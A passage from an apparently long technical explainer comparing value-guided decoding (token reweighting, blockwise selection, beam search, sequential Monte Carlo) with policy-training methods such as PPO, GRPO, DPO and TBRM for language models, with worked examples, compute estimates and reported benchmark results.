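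### Which training choices matter in Q♯

Zhou and colleagues tested each design choice on problems they held out from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. A one-billion-parameter network guided Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 8B on MATH.

| Version of Q♯ | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-type network, reward distribution, all prefixes, one round | 82.3% | 67.4% |
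| Same, but trained only on the prefix where the base model takes over | 80.5% | 64.5% |
| Same, but with a Q-type network | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Same, but with a squared-error loss | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| Same, with a second round of data | 83.5% | 68.5% |

Training on every prefix after the switch made the largest difference, although prefixes from the same response are not independent examples. The other differences are small. The GSM8K validation set has about 750 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Every change has the same direction on both datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The second round also added training data, so the guided policy's text may not account for all of the gain of about one point. Zhou and colleagues saw no major improvement after two rounds.

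### How accurate the scorers are

Mudgal and colleagues tested their scorers on held-out pairs of chat replies in which people had marked the better one. The full reward model chose the preferred reply 70.9% of the time, while the scorers CD-FUDGE and CD-Q chose it 62.9% and 63.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the scorers kept about three-fifths of the reward model's advantage over chance.

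The replies in this test were complete, which should be the easiest case for a value model because there was no future text to predict. A perfect scorer would have matched the reward model, so the lost accuracy comes from imperfect learning, which Mudgal and colleagues attribute mainly to noisy training data. The scorers had also trained on a different collection of conversations, so unfamiliar text may have contributed.

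Steering requires finer distinctions than this test does. A decoder compares candidates that share a prefix and differ by one token, so their true values are often close, and a small error can reverse their order. A small β magnifies such errors. If the estimated difference between two candidates is wrong by 0.1, their relative odds change by a factor of 1.1 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. Mudgal and colleagues accordingly describe good accuracy on finished replies as necessary but not sufficient. In their chat experiments, using the scorers to reweight single tokens improved little on other methods, but using them to choose among longer blocks of text helped substantially. Blocks probably differ more in value than single tokens do, which makes them easier to rank.

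To test a value network's estimates on unfinished text, Han and colleagues had the base model complete each partial response ten times and compared the average reward with the network's prediction. Increasing the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples reduced the mean squared error from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the average reward of the guided text from 0.29 to 0.41.

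## How does a value function guide sampling, and what does it cost?

A decoder can score text with a value model after every token, after every block of tokens, or only when a response is complete. Frequent scoring allows earlier correction, but each score takes computation and can delay the next token.

### Reweighting each token

Token-level guidance adds value/β to each candidate's logit before sampling a token. To see how much β matters, suppose a chatbot is replying to a complaint, the reward is a politeness score from 0 to 1, and the base model has three candidates for the first word. The values here are expected rewards under the base model, so they are the same at both settings of β, whereas soft values would change with β.

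| Next token | Base probability | Value | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfortunately | 50% | 0.3 | 39.4% | 0.6% |
| Thanks | 30% | 0.6 | 31.9% | 6.9% |
| Sorry | 20% | 0.9 | 28.7% | 92.5% |

At β = 1, guidance multiplies the odds of "Sorry" over "Unfortunately" by 1.8 and raises the expected value from 0.51 under the base model to 0.57, with a KL divergence of 0.03 for this step. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 400 and raises the expected value to 0.88, with a KL divergence of 1.29.

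To save computation, decoders usually score only the k most probable tokens. Han and colleagues use k = 20 and give every other token the average value of those 20. Without this default, value/β would be added only to the logits of the scored tokens, so adding a constant to every reward would change the output. Removing the default considerably lowered performance on a summarisation task.

A cutoff can also leave the best token unscored. With k = 2 in the example, the decoder doesn't score "Sorry" and gives it the average of the other two values, 0.45, which lowers its probability at β = 0.1 from 92.5% to 12%. A small k works if the base model already ranks good tokens highly. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 gave Han and colleagues only the five most probable tokens, yet reweighting those five raised the model's success rate at calling a home-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5%.

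### Choosing among blocks

Mudgal and colleagues also use their value model to choose among longer pieces of text. The decoder draws K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats from there. K and M replace β in controlling the strength of steering.

If a block is long enough to hold the whole response, this procedure becomes best-of-N, which draws N complete responses and returns the highest-scoring one. Because best-of-N scores only complete responses, it can use an ordinary reward model instead of a value function.

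Choosing among candidates for each part of a response makes better use of the same amount of generated text than choosing among complete responses. Suppose a response has four parts, and each part is good half the time, independently of the others. Only one response in 16 is good throughout, so best-of-4 finds one 23% of the time. Choosing the best of four candidates for each part succeeds 77% of the time, provided the value model can recognise a good part. In a test that rewarded longer replies, Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise selection with K = 6 achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50.

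Shorter blocks allow earlier correction, but their values are harder to tell apart, and the decoder makes more selections per response. Each selection can add drift. Mudgal and colleagues use this upper bound on the KL divergence:

(log K − (K − 1)/K) × number of blocks

For a 128-token response with K = 4, the bound is 2.5 with 32-token blocks and 10.2 with 8-token blocks. Shorter blocks therefore require a smaller K to stay within a given bound.

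Mudgal and colleagues varied the block size M on a chat task that rewarded helpful and harmless replies. At a given KL divergence, replies sampled with smaller blocks generally won fewer comparisons with the base model's replies. They tested no blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the efficiency advantage over best-of-N would disappear. For blockwise methods, they report the upper bound on KL divergence, which probably overstates the divergence more for short blocks because several of the K candidates are often identical. This may explain part of the apparent disadvantage of short blocks.

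Much longer blocks can suit longer responses. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) guided models through long mathematical solutions and found that blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best. The solutions in their training data average about 12,000 tokens, so one block is about a third of a solution.

### Keeping several drafts

Beam search keeps several blocks at each step, so the decoder isn't committed to a single prefix that the value model may have scored too high. In the version that Wang and colleagues prefer, the decoder draws N blocks, keeps the best half, draws two continuations of each and again keeps the best half. When the solutions are complete, it groups them by answer, adds up the value scores in each group and returns the answer with the highest total.

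An experiment tested this on four sets of competition problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a budget of 256 solutions per problem. Beam search with the weighted vote reached 45.7% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for the same vote over 256 independent solutions and 39.7% for a simple majority vote. Scoring finished solutions therefore accounted for 3.5 points of the six-point gain, and guidance during generation accounted for the other 2.5. The 2.5-point gain is less certain because the two accuracies being compared have reported margins of 1.0 and 1.4 points.

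Beam search looks for high scores and does not try to reproduce the tilted distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo does, by keeping K drafts and choosing among them at random. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, extend each draft by one token and give it a weight. If the base model proposes the token, the weight is

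exp((soft value after the token − soft value before it) / β)

The decoder then draws K drafts from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising drafts may be copied several times, and weak ones tend to disappear. An inaccurate value model makes the method less efficient, but the output still approaches the tilted distribution as K grows, because the actual reward replaces the value estimate at the last token.

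Proposing tokens from the base model can require a large K. Zhao and colleagues prove that, among proposals for a single step, the token reweighting described above minimises the variance of the weights. With exact soft values, all the weights would be equal, so resampling would be unnecessary. If the base model proposes every token and the decoder never resamples, the method reduces to soft best-of-N.

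Resampling too often can fill the set with copies of one draft. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes the common remedy of resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. Four drafts with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9, about the same as two equally weighted drafts.

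### Total compute

Let m be the compute the base model needs to process one token, and n the compute the value model needs. Han and colleagues give formulas for the compute used by a trained policy, best-of-N and top-k guidance. The table divides out the response-length factor, which all three formulas share, and applies the same accounting to blockwise selection. It assumes the best-of-N reward model is the same size as the value model.

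| Method | Compute per response token | If n = m/7 | If n = m | When output can appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | m | 1m | 1m | After the first token |
| Top-20 guidance | m + 20n | 3.9m | 21m | After the first token |
| Best of 6 blocks | 6(m + n) | 6.9m | 12m | After the first block |
| Best-of-50 | 50(m + n) | 57m | 100m | After all 50 responses |

The column for n = m/7 represents a one-billion-parameter value model guiding a seven-billion-parameter base model. Han and colleagues tested such a pair on a chat task, where it won 68% of comparisons with the unsteered model, though larger value models did better. When the two models are the same size, top-20 guidance takes more compute than choosing among six blocks. A Q-type network, which scores every token in one pass, would reduce the compute for token guidance to about m + n.

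Estimates of the compute needed to score blocks differ widely. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring takes well under 1% of the compute used for generation, because they use value scores only at the end of each block. The formulas above add n for every token the value model processes, so a value model as large as the generator would double the compute. Scoring a block is still much faster than generating it, since the value model can process all the block's tokens in parallel.

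### Latency, memory and streaming

Two methods that use the same total compute can make a user wait for very different lengths of time. Best-of-N can generate its candidates in parallel, so on idle hardware 50 responses may take little longer than one, but the user sees nothing until every candidate is complete. Top-k guidance can display each token as soon as it is chosen, but the base model and then the value model must run before each choice.

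Blockwise selection can stream its output with a delay of M tokens. Beam search and sequential Monte Carlo are harder to stream because they may later discard a draft, so they can safely display only the text that all remaining drafts share.

Guidance also needs memory for the value model and for each parallel draft's intermediate results. A trained policy avoids this extra memory use because it runs as one model and produces one response.

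### Steering fewer tokens

One way to reduce sampling time is to guide only some tokens and sample the rest from the base model. Liu and colleagues compared guiding every token with guiding every second or fourth token. Guiding every token took 2.7 times as long as guiding every fourth token for summaries and 4.4 times as long for dialogue. Less frequent guidance produced similar or higher rewards at a given KL divergence.

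*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* chooses the positions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the base model is about the next token:

entropy = −Σ over tokens of π_ref(token | prefix) × log π_ref(token | prefix)

The three candidates in the complaint example have an entropy of 1.03. The best threshold in the paper's experiments was typically about 1.0, so that position would just qualify for guidance. Choosing positions by entropy worked better than choosing them at random or by attention patterns. Steering only the first few tokens was competitive on safety prompts but did worse on general instructions, where uncertain positions are spread more evenly through the response.

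Rewards usually peaked when the decoder steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. In most settings, steering about 20% was enough to match best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the compute. The formulas above give a similar saving. With ten candidates and a value model as large as the base model, the base model's compute is m. The value model adds 2m to score the candidates for one token in five and 0.8m to process the remaining tokens. The total is 3.8m, compared with 16m for best-of-8.

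The method can also improve the candidates in best-of-N, so fewer are needed. On an H200 GPU, the combination was 5.5 to 18.9 times as fast as best-of-N alone at matched quality for three small models. For Qwen3-4B, sampling time fell from 85 seconds to 9, but memory use rose from 8.6 to 19.7 gigabytes. These tests ran one prompt at a time, so the speedup may differ on a server that processes many prompts together.

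Entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens matter. If the base model assigns a very high probability to a harmful opening, its entropy at that point is low, so the decoder would not intervene.

Two other methods reduce the work that guidance requires. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the reward model's gradients to choose "nudging" tokens and inserts them at only a few positions. *FastGuide* (2026) works with diffusion language models, which fill in a response over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. Ordinary guidance for these models took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as best-of-N and raised the reward by 0.6 to 1.0 points. FastGuide took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as best-of-N and raised it by 0.1 to 0.65 points.

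### Drafting with a smaller model

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. This speedup disappears when a system generates many candidates in parallel. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) therefore has the small model draft whole reasoning steps.

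The small model writes several candidates for the next step. A process reward model, which scores partial solutions, gives each candidate a score r. The large model calculates how likely it would have been to write each one, and the method adjusts the score to

r + β log(π_large(step) / π_small(step))

This lowers the score of steps that are more probable under the small model than under the large one. At the β of 0.05 used in the experiments, a step that is ten times less probable under the large model than under the small one loses about 0.12. The method then draws a candidate, giving more weight to higher adjusted scores, and keeps it if its adjusted score is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the large model writes new candidates and the method chooses among those.

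A 1.7-billion-parameter model drafted steps for a 14-billion-parameter one. With four candidates per step, the method kept 88% of the drafted steps, and solutions took 28% less time than when the large model wrote every candidate. With 16 candidates, it produced 51% more steps per second, but its solutions had more steps, so total time fell by only about 26%. Accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. Each of the three models ran on its own GPU, and the process reward model accounted for much of the runtime.

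Geuter and colleagues prove that choosing by adjusted score approaches the tilted distribution for each step as the number of candidates grows. However, at this β and with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound requires more than 10^17 candidates to guarantee a KL divergence below 1, so the support for using 4 or 16 comes from the experiments.

Policy training can also reduce the search needed. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a model already trained with DPO. With K = 8, this combination performed about as well as blockwise selection from the base model with K = 32, at a similar total KL divergence of about 5.

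### When training becomes cheaper

Policy training has a large one-off cost, while guidance adds a cost to every generated token. The two approaches use equal compute when

tokens generated = (policy training cost − value training cost) / extra cost per guided token

In a dialogue experiment by Liu and colleagues, with an eight-billion-parameter base model and a one-billion-parameter value model, one training batch took 4 × 10^15 arithmetic operations for DPO and 0.25 × 10^15 for value augmented sampling. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so scoring the top 20 candidates at each step with this value model adds about 4 × 10^10 operations per generated token. At that rate, generating roughly 94,000 tokens uses up the computation saved on one training batch.

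For a training run of 1,000 batches, the break-even point is 94 million tokens, or about 730,000 replies of 128 tokens each. A service that sends 100,000 replies a day would reach it in about a week. Guiding only one token in four would raise the break-even point to roughly 2.5 million replies. The estimate assumes the same number of batches for both methods and leaves out the compute needed to generate training responses. A form of policy training that uses more compute would also raise the break-even point.

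The one-off computation needed to build a value model also varies widely. Each value model for sparse junction steering took a few hours to train on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues generated more than 30 billion tokens of training data for theirs. If each problem uses 64 solutions of about 12,000 tokens, guided search generates that many tokens after about 39,000 problems. A developer with fewer problems to solve would generate more tokens to train the value model than to use it.

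## How does training change the model's own weights?

To train a policy, an algorithm has to work out which changes to the weights would raise the expected reward. It can't differentiate the reward directly, because the reward depends on sampled tokens. A small change in the weights makes a token slightly more or less probable, but doesn't turn it into a slightly different token. Policy-gradient methods differentiate the probabilities instead.

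### REINFORCE and the baseline

For a prompt x, the expected reward is

J = Σ_y π(y|x) × r(x, y)

and only π depends on the weights. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) × r(x, y) × ∇log π(y|x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from π, so a program can estimate it from samples, as in REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The model writes a response, and the algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction r × ∇log π(y|x). The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update multiplies each token's gradient by the same r.

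These estimates are correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a model chooses between two replies with equal probability, and their rewards are 11 and 10. The gradient of the sampled reply's log-probability with respect to the better reply's logit is +0.5 if the model samples the better reply and −0.5 if it samples the other. REINFORCE multiplies this gradient by the reward, so its estimate is +5.5 half the time and −5 the other half. The average, 0.25, is the true gradient, but each estimate is at least 20 times that size and half of them have the wrong sign.

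Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 changes the rewards to +0.5 and −0.5, and both samples then give exactly 0.25. The average stays the same for any baseline b that doesn't depend on the sampled response, because

average of b × ∇log π(y|x) = b × Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The baseline can also differ from one prefix to the next, as long as it doesn't depend on the token that follows. Under suitable conditions, the expected reward is the baseline that minimises the noise, as Gong, Ye and colleagues explain in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026). This expected reward is the value function of the current policy, so even a pure policy-gradient method can benefit from value estimates.

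### PPO

PPO learns its baseline with a critic. In early RLHF systems, the critic was typically a copy of the language model that output a single number, according to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026). Once the reward model has scored a batch of responses, PPO combines the scores with the critic's values to calculate an advantage for every token. It then updates the policy and the critic, often several times on the same batch, before collecting new responses.

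The simplest advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value for the prefix. PPO usually uses a more general formula, generalised advantage estimation:

advantage of token t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

δ_t = reward at token t + V(next prefix) − V(prefix)

Suppose a critic gives a prefix a value of 0.5. The next token raises the value to 0.8, but the token after that ends the response with a wrong answer and a reward of 0. The two δ terms are +0.3 and −0.8. At λ = 1, the first token's advantage is −0.5, the reward minus the original value. At λ = 0, it is +0.3, so training makes the token more likely even though the response failed. A low λ reduces noise by relying on the critic's later estimates, but errors in those estimates bias the gradient. At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors can add noise but don't bias the gradient.

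Reusing a batch creates another problem, since the responses came from the policy as it was before the first update. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For each token, the algorithm maximises the smaller of

ρ × advantage and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising the ratio above 1.2 no longer improves the objective, so the gradient for that token becomes zero. The same happens below 0.8 when the advantage is negative. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the gradient can still correct the mistake.

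Clipping limits how much the policy can change in one round, but not how much it can change over many rounds. A token that starts at 10% and gains a factor of 1.2 in each round reaches 62% after ten rounds. The KL penalty controls this longer drift. In RLHF, PPO typically subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward at each token. In the earlier example with "bad", "person" and "simple", the steered policy would lose 0.35 each time it sampled "person", whose probability had risen from 10% to 41%, and gain 0.25 each time it sampled "bad". The average over the three tokens, weighted by the steered policy's probabilities, is the penalty of 0.11 from that example. With these penalties in the reward, the critic estimates expected reward minus future penalties, which for the optimal policy equals the soft value.

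### GRPO

GRPO replaces the critic with a group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a model attempts a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Normalised advantage |
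|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Second, third and fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in the first response gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other responses gets −0.58. The update then uses PPO's ratio and clipping. The original version puts the KL penalty directly in the objective instead of subtracting it from the reward.

The group mean estimates the value of the prompt but not of later prefixes. If the second response goes wrong only in its last line, GRPO lowers the probability of its correct steps along with the error. Training still works because correct steps tend to appear more often in successful responses, so their advantages are positive on average. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. In a transformer, the gradient for a late token also flows through attention to the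 network's internal states at earlier positions, and they argue that this gradient carries some of the information a critic would supply. Their result is exact for continuous outputs but only approximate for the discrete tokens of real text.

A group in which every response gets the same reward has advantages of zero and teaches the model nothing. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 66% of groups of four are wasted in this way, compared with 19% of groups of 16. Larger groups leave fewer prompts for the same number of responses, however. Gong and colleagues derive the best compromise:

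group size = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, and c₃ measures the noise from estimating the baseline with a finite group. If c₃ is 49 times c₁, the best group size is 8. The ratio changes during training, and in the paper's experiments, adjusting the group size to follow it worked better than using fixed sizes.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable. In a group of 16, it multiplies the advantages by 4.1 when there is one success and by 2 when there are eight, so problems the model almost always fails or almost always solves get extra weight. Graded rewards can make the imbalance far worse. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found standard deviations that differed between groups by orders of magnitude, so tiny differences in reward could count as much as large ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits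 the division.

### DPO

DPO also changes the model's weights, but it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. If people preferred response A to response B, it minimises

−log σ(β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry loss for training a reward model, with the policy's log ratios in place of the reward scores. The gradient raises the probability of A relative to B, most strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

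DPO updates a policy directly, in a way that resembles supervised classification. It isn't a policy-gradient method, because it doesn't sample from the current policy or estimate the gradient of expected reward. This makes training simpler, but under the standard method the policy gets no feedback on new kinds of response it starts to produce.

### Training the weights with a value objective

TBRM, the method of Yuan and colleagues, trains the model's weights by regression. It starts from the identity that an optimal policy's log ratio equals the reward minus the prompt's soft value, and it minimises the squared error in that identity:

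[V(prompt) − r/β + log(π(response)/π_ref(response))]²

V(prompt) here is the prompt's soft value divided by β. TBRM estimates it from the model's own logits, as the log of the summed exponentials of the first-token logits, and trains this estimate to match it. The logits can store this extra number because the token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The values of later prefixes cancel when the errors are summed over the response, so TBRM needs only the final reward.

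In the earlier mathematics example, the success rate is 10% and β is 0.25, so r/β is 4 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the correct V(prompt) is 1.85. The loss is zero when the trained model matches the tilted distribution, which makes every correct response exp(2.15), or 8.6, times as probable as under the base model and every wrong one 0.16 times as probable.

This loss specifies both the direction and the size of the change to the model, while a policy gradient gives only the direction. It therefore needs no critic, probability ratio or clipping, and the training responses can come from any source. Yuan and colleagues prove that the method approaches the optimal policy if the network can represent the optimal Q-function and the training text covers the relevant prefixes.

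In their experiments, the current model wrote the training responses, as in PPO. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The table averages the accuracies they report on six benchmarks: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
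| Base model | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

On the 7B model with one response per prompt, TBRM took 22.5% less time per training step than PPO and used a third less GPU memory, mainly because it has no critic. With four responses, its time and memory were similar to GRPO's. TBRM with one response was 3.1 times as fast per step as GRPO with four, but its average accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

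The savings are clearer than the gains in accuracy, which are only about one point at equal numbers of responses. Two of the benchmarks have just 30 problems each. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.002, so r/β is 500 for a correct answer. The target distribution then gives wrong answers almost no probability, so the experiments show little about how well the method controls drift.

KL-regularised Q-learning, or KLQ, combines a policy and a value function into one Q-function. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, define it as

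Q(prefix, token) = β log(π(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix)) + V(prefix)

The model supplies the policy π, and an extra output layer supplies the value estimate V. Training minimises the squared difference between Q and a λ-weighted mix of later value estimates and the final reward. Since π is part of Q, correcting the Q-values also changes the policy, so training needs no separate policy objective.

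Brown and colleagues prove that each KLQ update has the same result as an update of a modified PPO. This version of PPO has no clipping. Its policy maximises the average of

ρ × advantage − κ × KL(new policy ‖ previous policy) − β × KL(new policy ‖ base model)

and its value function has a slightly different target from the usual one. The weight κ equals β(1 − α)/α, where α is the fraction of the way that the training target moves from the current Q-value to the new estimate. Moving halfway makes κ equal to β, and smaller moves hold the new policy closer to the previous one.

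The equivalence applies when both methods solve each round's optimisation exactly. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps with a neural network, so the two methods can give different results. The experiments also set α to 1, which makes κ zero and removes the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. So the theorem connects KLQ to a method related to PPO, but doesn't imply that KLQ and ordinary PPO will produce the same model.

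Brown and colleagues used both methods to train one-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues. Rewards, drift and training times were similar. GPT-4o mini chose KLQ's responses more often at every β tested, but each comparison used only 32 prompts, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

A third approach, *Q-SFT*, treats token probabilities, instead of logits, as Q-values. It learns them from existing data with a modified form of supervised fine-tuning, mainly for tasks with many turns, and needs no new output layer.

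### Why critics are returning

After DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO in 2025, open-source developers largely abandoned critics, which need extra memory and often estimate values badly. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a PPO critic could predict if the chance of success rose or fell between two points in a solution. They estimated the actual chance at each point by having the policy complete the partial solution 128 times. The critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one solution, a false claim that an equation had only one root lowered the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by 4.

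Their method, tracking-value PPO, changes how the critic calculates its estimates. An ordinary critic produces a new value for each prefix. The TPPO critic produces an increment for each token, adds the increments up and converts the total from log-odds to a probability. Bayes' rule motivates this design, since for a pass-or-fail reward

change in log-odds of success = log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)]

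If a token is three times as likely in solutions that will succeed as in those that will fail, it triples the odds of success, which raises a probability of 50% to 75%.

With eight responses per prompt, TPPO raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 34.6% for PPO and 35.4% for GRPO. For the 8B model, the figures were 45.9%, 37.5% and 38.5%. It is less clear why TPPO does better. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy, the new design predicted the direction of change 52.7% of the time, only two points better than an ordinary critic with the same loss. During full training, the difference grew to between four and seven points, and the accuracy of the advantages' signs improved by 15 to 20 points. Better overall estimates of a prefix's value may therefore matter more than tracking each change.

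Whether a critic is worth its cost also depends on the batch size, the number of responses in each update. Larger batches average away noise but can't remove the bias from a critic's errors. Wei and colleagues describe the expected agreement between an estimated gradient and the true one, measured as cosine similarity, as roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν is the noise and c is the agreement that an unlimited batch would reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 100 responses PPO's agreement is 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.22. With 10,000 responses the order reverses, to 0.78 and 0.91, and the two are equal at about 2,200.

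PPO's advantage in training runs disappeared as batches grew. On mathematics problems with a three-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version at 1,024 and above. For agents doing long command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO needed 18–29% less compute for the same result. The agent results come from a single training run per setting. All the PPO critics were pretrained and had access to reference answers or grading tests, so plain PPO might do worse.

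Giving a critic such information is a recent idea in language-model training. A reference solution doesn't depend on the next token, so using it in the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks, and the informed critic produced the highest training rewards on all four. The largest gain was on Sudoku, where the critic was given the completed grid. However, a critic that depends on the answer can't guide generation on new problems, because the answer isn't known yet.

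Critics have also worked in much larger models. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a critic to train a 397-billion-parameter model, which averaged 87.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1% for a modern version of GRPO. At 35 billion parameters, their method averaged 80.5% on seven benchmarks and GRPO averaged 76.4%. With one response per prompt, their method reached 80.9%, while two methods without a critic peaked at 70.4% and 67.4% and then declined.

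The 35-billion-parameter runs also used the critic to select training problems. It estimated the chance of success on each problem before the model wrote anything, and the system favoured problems with estimates close to 50%, which are the least likely to produce groups of responses with identical rewards. Those results therefore combine the effects of better advantage estimates and better problem selection. The 397-billion-parameter run selected problems uniformly, so its smaller gain of 2.2 points is clearer evidence that the critic's advantage estimates help.

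### Why policy training dominates, and what remains afterwards

A pretrained language model is already a policy, so policy training can start from sensible text and improve it, while a value function has no such starting point. Brown and colleagues consider initialising the Q-function a key barrier to value-based training, and they designed KLQ's formula to start from the pretrained policy. Yuan and colleagues suspect that developers also avoided value learning because its classical algorithms repeatedly train on their own estimates, which tends to be less stable at large scale.

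Convenience also favors GRPO, which needs only a way to sample responses and score them. The finished model takes no more compute to run than the base model. Critic-free training remains common at large developers in 2026, and Shen and colleagues cite reports from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi as examples. The new critics improve the training signal for the policy, which still runs alone after training.

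A full PPO system for RLHF holds four models in memory during training: the policy, the base model, the reward model and the critic. Only the policy is needed afterwards. Venkatraman and colleagues call the critic, or value model, an auxiliary tool for optimisation, though Liu and colleagues still use it after training to guide a search. Developers can keep the reward model to rank finished responses, evaluate later versions or train the next model. Systems that check answers with a program instead don't have a reward model.

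The critic can have a lasting effect on the model even if it is discarded after training. PPO implementations often use one network for both the policy and the critic, with a separate output layer for each. Developers can delete the critic's output layer, but training the critic has already changed the shared weights that the policy uses to produce text.

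## Which approach has performed better in direct comparisons?

On preference tasks, such as writing helpful replies, value-guided decoding has usually beaten PPO and DPO in published tests, but it used more compute per response and some of the trained models it beat were weak. In mathematics, few tests compare a value model directly with a trained policy. Researchers have more often compared trained policies with better ways of sampling from a model without policy training, and the trained policies remain ahead on hard problems. The largest trained policies in these tests are small, with about eight billion parameters.

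### Length, helpfulness and summaries

Mudgal and colleagues compared controlled decoding with three policy-training methods on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model: PPO, DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with extra regularisation. For DPO and IPO, they generated new preference pairs from the current policy during training and labelled them with the reward function, which should make both baselines stronger than training on fixed pairs would. They varied each method's steering strength and compared the rewards achieved at a given KL divergence.

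The first test rewarded long replies, because a program can measure length exactly. Blockwise selection with the CD-Q scorer matched best-of-N and did better than all three trained policies. Token-by-token guidance also beat DPO and IPO. Blockwise selection did much worse with the CD-FUDGE scorer, whose length predictions were noisier.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared each method's replies with the base model's. At a given KL divergence, blockwise selection won far more of these comparisons than PPO or IPO. It also beat IPO, the only trained policy in that test, on summaries of Reddit posts. Best-of-N, which ranks complete replies with the full reward model rather than the less accurate value scorers, did better than blockwise selection on both tasks.

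Blockwise selection generates K candidates for every block, while a trained policy normally generates one response. To match the number of candidates, Mudgal and colleagues sampled K responses from the DPO model and kept the longest, with K set to 4, 8 or 16. Blockwise selection still produced longer responses at a given KL divergence, and its lead grew with K. They conclude that it is strictly better than DPO even at equal throughput, but this test covered only the length reward. When they used four candidates from a DPO-trained model to improve helpfulness, choosing among blocks did no better than choosing among complete responses.

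Han and colleagues tested value augmented sampling on Llama models with seven billion parameters. For summaries, they used separate rewards for attribution (whether the source supports every statement), coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. GPT-4 then chose between a summary from value augmented sampling and one from an alternative method. The table shows the share of comparisons it won against each alternative.

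| Reward | Unsteered model | PPO | PPO with tree search | FUDGE | Best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 73.1% | 64.8% | 62.2% | 59.2% | 49.7% |
| Main ideas | 77.0% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.3% |
| Conciseness | 74.9% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 49.2% |
| Average | 75.0% | 60.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 49.1% |

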